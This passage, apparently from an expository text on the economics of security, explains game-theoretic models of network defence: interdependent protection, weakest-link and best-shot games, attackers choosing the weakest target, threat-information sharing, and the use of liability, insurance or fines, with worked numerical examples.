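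The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies if a site that expects an attack is better off buying protection, and the attacker is better off attacking an unprotected site than not attacking. The players' best responses then form a cycle, as in the alarm game, because a site that the attacker always attacks will protect itself, and he will then move on to another.

Suppose an attack on either of two unprotected firms breaches that firm with probability 0.4, or passes through it and breaches the other with probability 0.25. The attacker gains the 100 that a breached firm loses, so an attack gains him 65 on average. An attack costs him 13, and protection costs a firm 10. In equilibrium, he attacks each firm with probability 1/4, which makes protection worth the 10 it costs. Each firm protects itself with probability 4/5, which reduces his average gain from an attack to 13, the same as its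 cost.

Here too, each side's probabilities come from the other's payoffs, so firms with more connections protect themselves more often. If firm A could also pass an attack to a third firm with probability 0.25, its probability of protecting itself would rise to 86%. A doesn't care about the third firm's losses, but the attacker does, so A needs this higher probability to remain an unattractive target.

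The limit of one attack matters more as the network grows. With five identical firms, the attacker can attack each one with probability one fifth. Each firm's expected direct loss is then 8, so none of them pays 10 for protection. The attack costs the firms 65 in total, while protecting all five would cost 50.

Chan and colleagues tried their model on a map of the Internet from 2010, with 27,106 sites and 100,402 one-way connections. Each site was a network under common management, such as an Internet provider's. They invented the costs and probabilities, and now set protection to block almost all attacks arriving from neighbours. A learning program repeatedly adjusted each player's strategy towards a better response.

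When the sites had the same basic costs and losses, the program found two kinds of equilibrium, and no site bought protection in either. The attacker concentrated on about 1,000 sites, mostly ones with few connections. The sites probably went unprotected because the attacker could make only one attack. Protection cost a thousandth of the loss from a breach, so it was worth buying only for a site with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being the target.

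With randomly chosen costs and losses, some sites did protect themselves, but how often they did so depended on how exact the solution was. In rougher solutions, most sites protected themselves almost always or almost never, while in more exact ones, many did so about half the time. The experiment shows that a computer can find approximate equilibria for a network of this size, but it is weak evidence about what Internet providers would do.

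### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Protection is often a matter of degree, and the effect of one defender's effort depends on how it combines with the others'. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer and compares three cases, in which security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort (the weakest link) or on the largest (the best shot).

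*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives examples from computer networks. Total effort matters when an attacker wants to slow down a file transfer that many machines share. The weakest link matters when one bad password lets an intruder into an entire organisation. The best shot matters when many machines hold copies of a document that a censor wants to remove, because one surviving copy is enough to keep it available.

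Suppose each firm gains 10 if a shared system stays secure, a unit of effort costs 1, and the system fails with probability e^(−F), where F is the total, smallest or largest effort among the firms. A firm deciding for itself stops adding effort when another unit would gain it less than 1, which happens at a failure probability of 10%. Firms that decide together count everyone's gains and costs.

| What counts | Two firms, separately | Two firms, together | Ten firms, separately | Ten firms, together |
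|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Weakest link | 10% to 100% | 10% | 10% to 100% | 10% |
| Best shot | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1% |

When security depends on the firms' total effort or on the single highest effort (best shot), firms do too little because they ignore how their work benefits others, and the shortfall grows with the number of firms. When security depends on the lowest effort (weakest link), separate firms can reach the best result, but any lower level of effort shared by all firms is also an equilibrium, because no firm gains by doing more than the others.

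Differences between firms have opposite effects in the total-effort and weakest-link cases. If one of the two firms gains only 2 from a secure system, it does nothing in the total-effort case, and the other firm keeps the failure probability at 10%. In the weakest-link case, the firm that gains less limits the security of the whole system, and the failure probability is at least 50%. The two firms would reduce this to 17% if they decided together.

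The order of moves also matters. In the weakest-link game, Varian finds that the firms reach the best equilibrium if one acts first and the other can see what it does. The first firm can safely make an effort because it knows the second will match it. When security depends on total effort, the first firm can instead leave the work to the other, so security stays the same or gets worse.

Grossklags and colleagues extended these games to any number of players and let them buy "self-insurance", such as backups, which reduces the damage from a breach but not its probability. Suppose a firm's expected loss is 40 without security, full protection costs 10 and full backups cost 20. In the weakest-link game, the firm prefers backups if it expects the least protected firm to provide less than two-thirds of full protection. Firms in a large group therefore have less reason to rely on each other's protection.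 If each of 100 firms independently has a 1% chance of neglecting its protection, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

They also conclude that the best-shot game has no equilibrium with protection, because everyone stops protecting as soon as someone else protects. This is true only if all players must behave alike. With the payoffs they use in the paper, one player can protect fully while the others do nothing, and no player gains by changing. The difficulty is agreeing on which player protects.

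People may not find these equilibria easily. *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) reports a pilot experiment in which players showed some willingness to experiment but rarely converged.

### Pushing the attack onto someone else

In the games above, one defender's effort helps the others or at least doesn't harm them. But if an attacker looks for the easiest victim, better protection at one firm sends him to another. Grossklags and colleagues call this the weakest-target game. It fits the case of a spammer who needs some machines to send mail from and doesn't care whose they are.

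This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The least protected firm wants slightly more protection than the next one, while every other firm wants to cut its spending until it is only just safer than the victim. In the mixed equilibrium, the firms can waste a lot of money outdoing each other. Suppose ten firms each face an expected loss of 40 if they are the weakest, backups cost 20 and full protection costs 50. Each firm loses 20 on average, or 200 in total. A coordinator could reduce the total to just over 20 by choosing one firm as the victim, buying it backups and having the others spend almost nothing, or could use a honeypot as the victim instead.

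*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) reports a similar waste in a Stackelberg game with several defenders. Each defender guards its own target, and the attacker chooses the least guarded one.

The usual rule that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor no longer works with several defenders, because they want different things. Two unprotected defenders could each assume that the attacker would choose the other, so neither would see a reason to spend anything. Lou and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker picks at random among equally attractive targets.

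Suppose a successful attack costs a defender 100 and guarding a target all the time costs 35. If everyone guards with the same probability below 1, any defender can escape the attack by guarding slightly more. The others respond in the same way until all guard all the time. No defender then wants to stop, because stopping would save 35 but lose 100.

For two defenders, this is also the best joint plan, since it costs 70 and prevents a loss of 100. For ten, it costs 350 to prevent the same single loss of 100, so their total cost would be lower with no protection. Economists call the ratio of these two totals, 3.5 here, the price of anarchy.

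The waste can be larger when each defender has several targets. With ten defenders and five targets each, there is no exact equilibrium. In the closest approximation, each defender guards every target 57% of the time, and the total cost is about 1,043, more than ten times the cost of leaving everything unguarded. No defender could gain more than about 4.3 by changing its strategy.

Lou and colleagues also found that the price of anarchy stays within a fixed limit for any number of defenders if targets lose something even when nobody attacks them. This additional loss raises both the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost, which brings their ratio closer to 1 without reducing the money wasted.

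When damage can spread, defenders can spend too little on protection as well as too much. Lou and colleagues simulated networks of 64 targets divided among different numbers of defenders. When damage rarely spread, the defenders tended to spend too much, especially if each had only one target. When damage spread easily, a moderate number of defenders often spent far too little, while 64 defenders came close to the best joint plan.

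This pattern reflects two opposing incentives: to divert attacks elsewhere and to rely on other defenders' protection. When each defender has one target, the incentive to divert attacks can offset the temptation to rely on others. Diversion may help a defender with several targets less, because the attacker may move to another of its targets or to a neighbour from which the damage spreads back. In simulations based on parts of real power grids, over-protection was more common than under-protection, even when damage spread fairly easily. The simulations computed approximate equilibria under assumed costs and did not measure what grid operators spend.

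### Sharing information about threats

Defenders can also help each other by reporting attacks and explaining how they stopped them. From the late 1990s, the US government encouraged industries to set up centres for this purpose. Nineteen technology companies announced one in 2001. Economists disagree about whether such sharing leads firms to invest more or less in security.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models shared information as a replacement for some of a firm's own security spending. If two firms would each spend 10 without sharing, and sharing lets each benefit from half of what the other spends, each can get the same security by spending 6.7, because 6.7 plus half of 6.7 is about 10. In the general model, sharing always reduces spending, but security may rise or fall, depending on how easily one firm's spending can replace the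 other's.

Each firm would rather receive information than give it. If the first firm in the example secretly stops sharing, the second has to spend 10 again. The first now benefits from half of that, so it needs to spend only 5. Gordon and colleagues conclude that a sharing agreement won't hold without an additional incentive.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached the opposite conclusion about investment. In their model, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. Better security increases customers' confidence in the whole industry and reduces the pressure on firms to compete on price. The benefits are greater for larger firms and in more competitive industries.

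Sharing information can harm a firm in this model, because the information may leak. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a security firm that cut ties with CERT, a government-funded reporting centre, in 2003. It claimed that CERT had passed the firm's reports of software flaws to third parties, including possible competitors.

The two models differ mainly in the benefits they include. Gordon and colleagues look at the cost of preventing breaches, while Gal-Or and Ghose emphasise sales. Sharing information could plausibly affect sales for companies that sell security products, because their customers care about shared knowledge of threats. This seems less likely for a hospital or a factory, whose customers rarely know what it shares.

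The players in both games are firms, with no attacker who responds to their choices. Hausken (2007), in *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks*, includes the size of the attack and finds that sharing and investment are substitutes, and that both first increase and then decrease as the attack grows. If a firm cuts its spending after joining a sharing group, the cut alone therefore doesn't show whether the firm is using better information efficiently, relying on others or giving up against a strong attacker.

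### When one defender is a reasonable assumption

The assumption of a single defender holds most clearly when one owner controls every machine and counts the losses on all of them, as in the earlier games about linked machines. A security manager who can recommend updates but can't make departments install them lacks this control and is only one of several defenders.

Separate firms can behave like a single owner if they have to pay for the damage they pass on. Suppose that in the first example protection costs 35 and an unprotected firm is liable for breaches that spread to its partner. Going without protection would then cost a firm at least 55 whatever its partner did, so both firms would protect themselves. However, it is difficult to prove where a breach came from. Kunreuther and Heal point to the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, where experts needed many months to trace the bag that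 carried the bomb.

The right liability rule also depends on how the defenders' efforts combine. Varian shows that making one firm pay for every failure can work when security depends on total effort, because the best plan is for the firm with the lowest costs to do all the work. When security depends on the weakest link, a firm that receives full compensation has no reason to make its own effort, and the system fails. A negligence rule avoids this problem by making a firm pay only if its effort falls below a set standard.

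Insurance can have the same effect as a single owner, but only if one insurer covers both firms. If the firms had separate insurers, a firm that bought protection while its partner had none would save 30 on its premium, less than the 35 that protection costs. A joint insurer could require both firms to protect themselves and reduce each premium by up to 55. But insurance can make matters worse if the insurer can't check what its customers do, since a firm with full cover has little reason to be careful.

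A regulator could instead fine unprotected firms. With two firms, a fine slightly above 5 would make protection the better choice for each, whatever the other did. In a network of ten, the fine would have to exceed 32, because protection is worth so little when nobody else has it. An industry association could achieve the same result by refusing to deal with unprotected members. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse bags from carriers that don't screen them, and a company could similarly refuse network access to careless suppliers.

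These measures make sense when firms protect themselves too little. If the main problem is an attacker who picks the weakest target, firms may already be spending too much, and a higher required standard could add to the waste. A regulator therefore needs to know whether attacks mostly spread from one firm to others or shift from better-protected firms to weaker ones.

In the two-firm example, the single-owner model gives the right prediction if protection costs less than 30 or more than 55, because separate owners would then make the same choices as a single owner. A firm can also use a two-player model for its own decision by treating its partners' protection as a fixed feature of the network. If the partner is unprotected and won't change, the firm in the example is right not to spend 35. But the model would not show that the two firms could save 20 each by agreeing to protect themselves.
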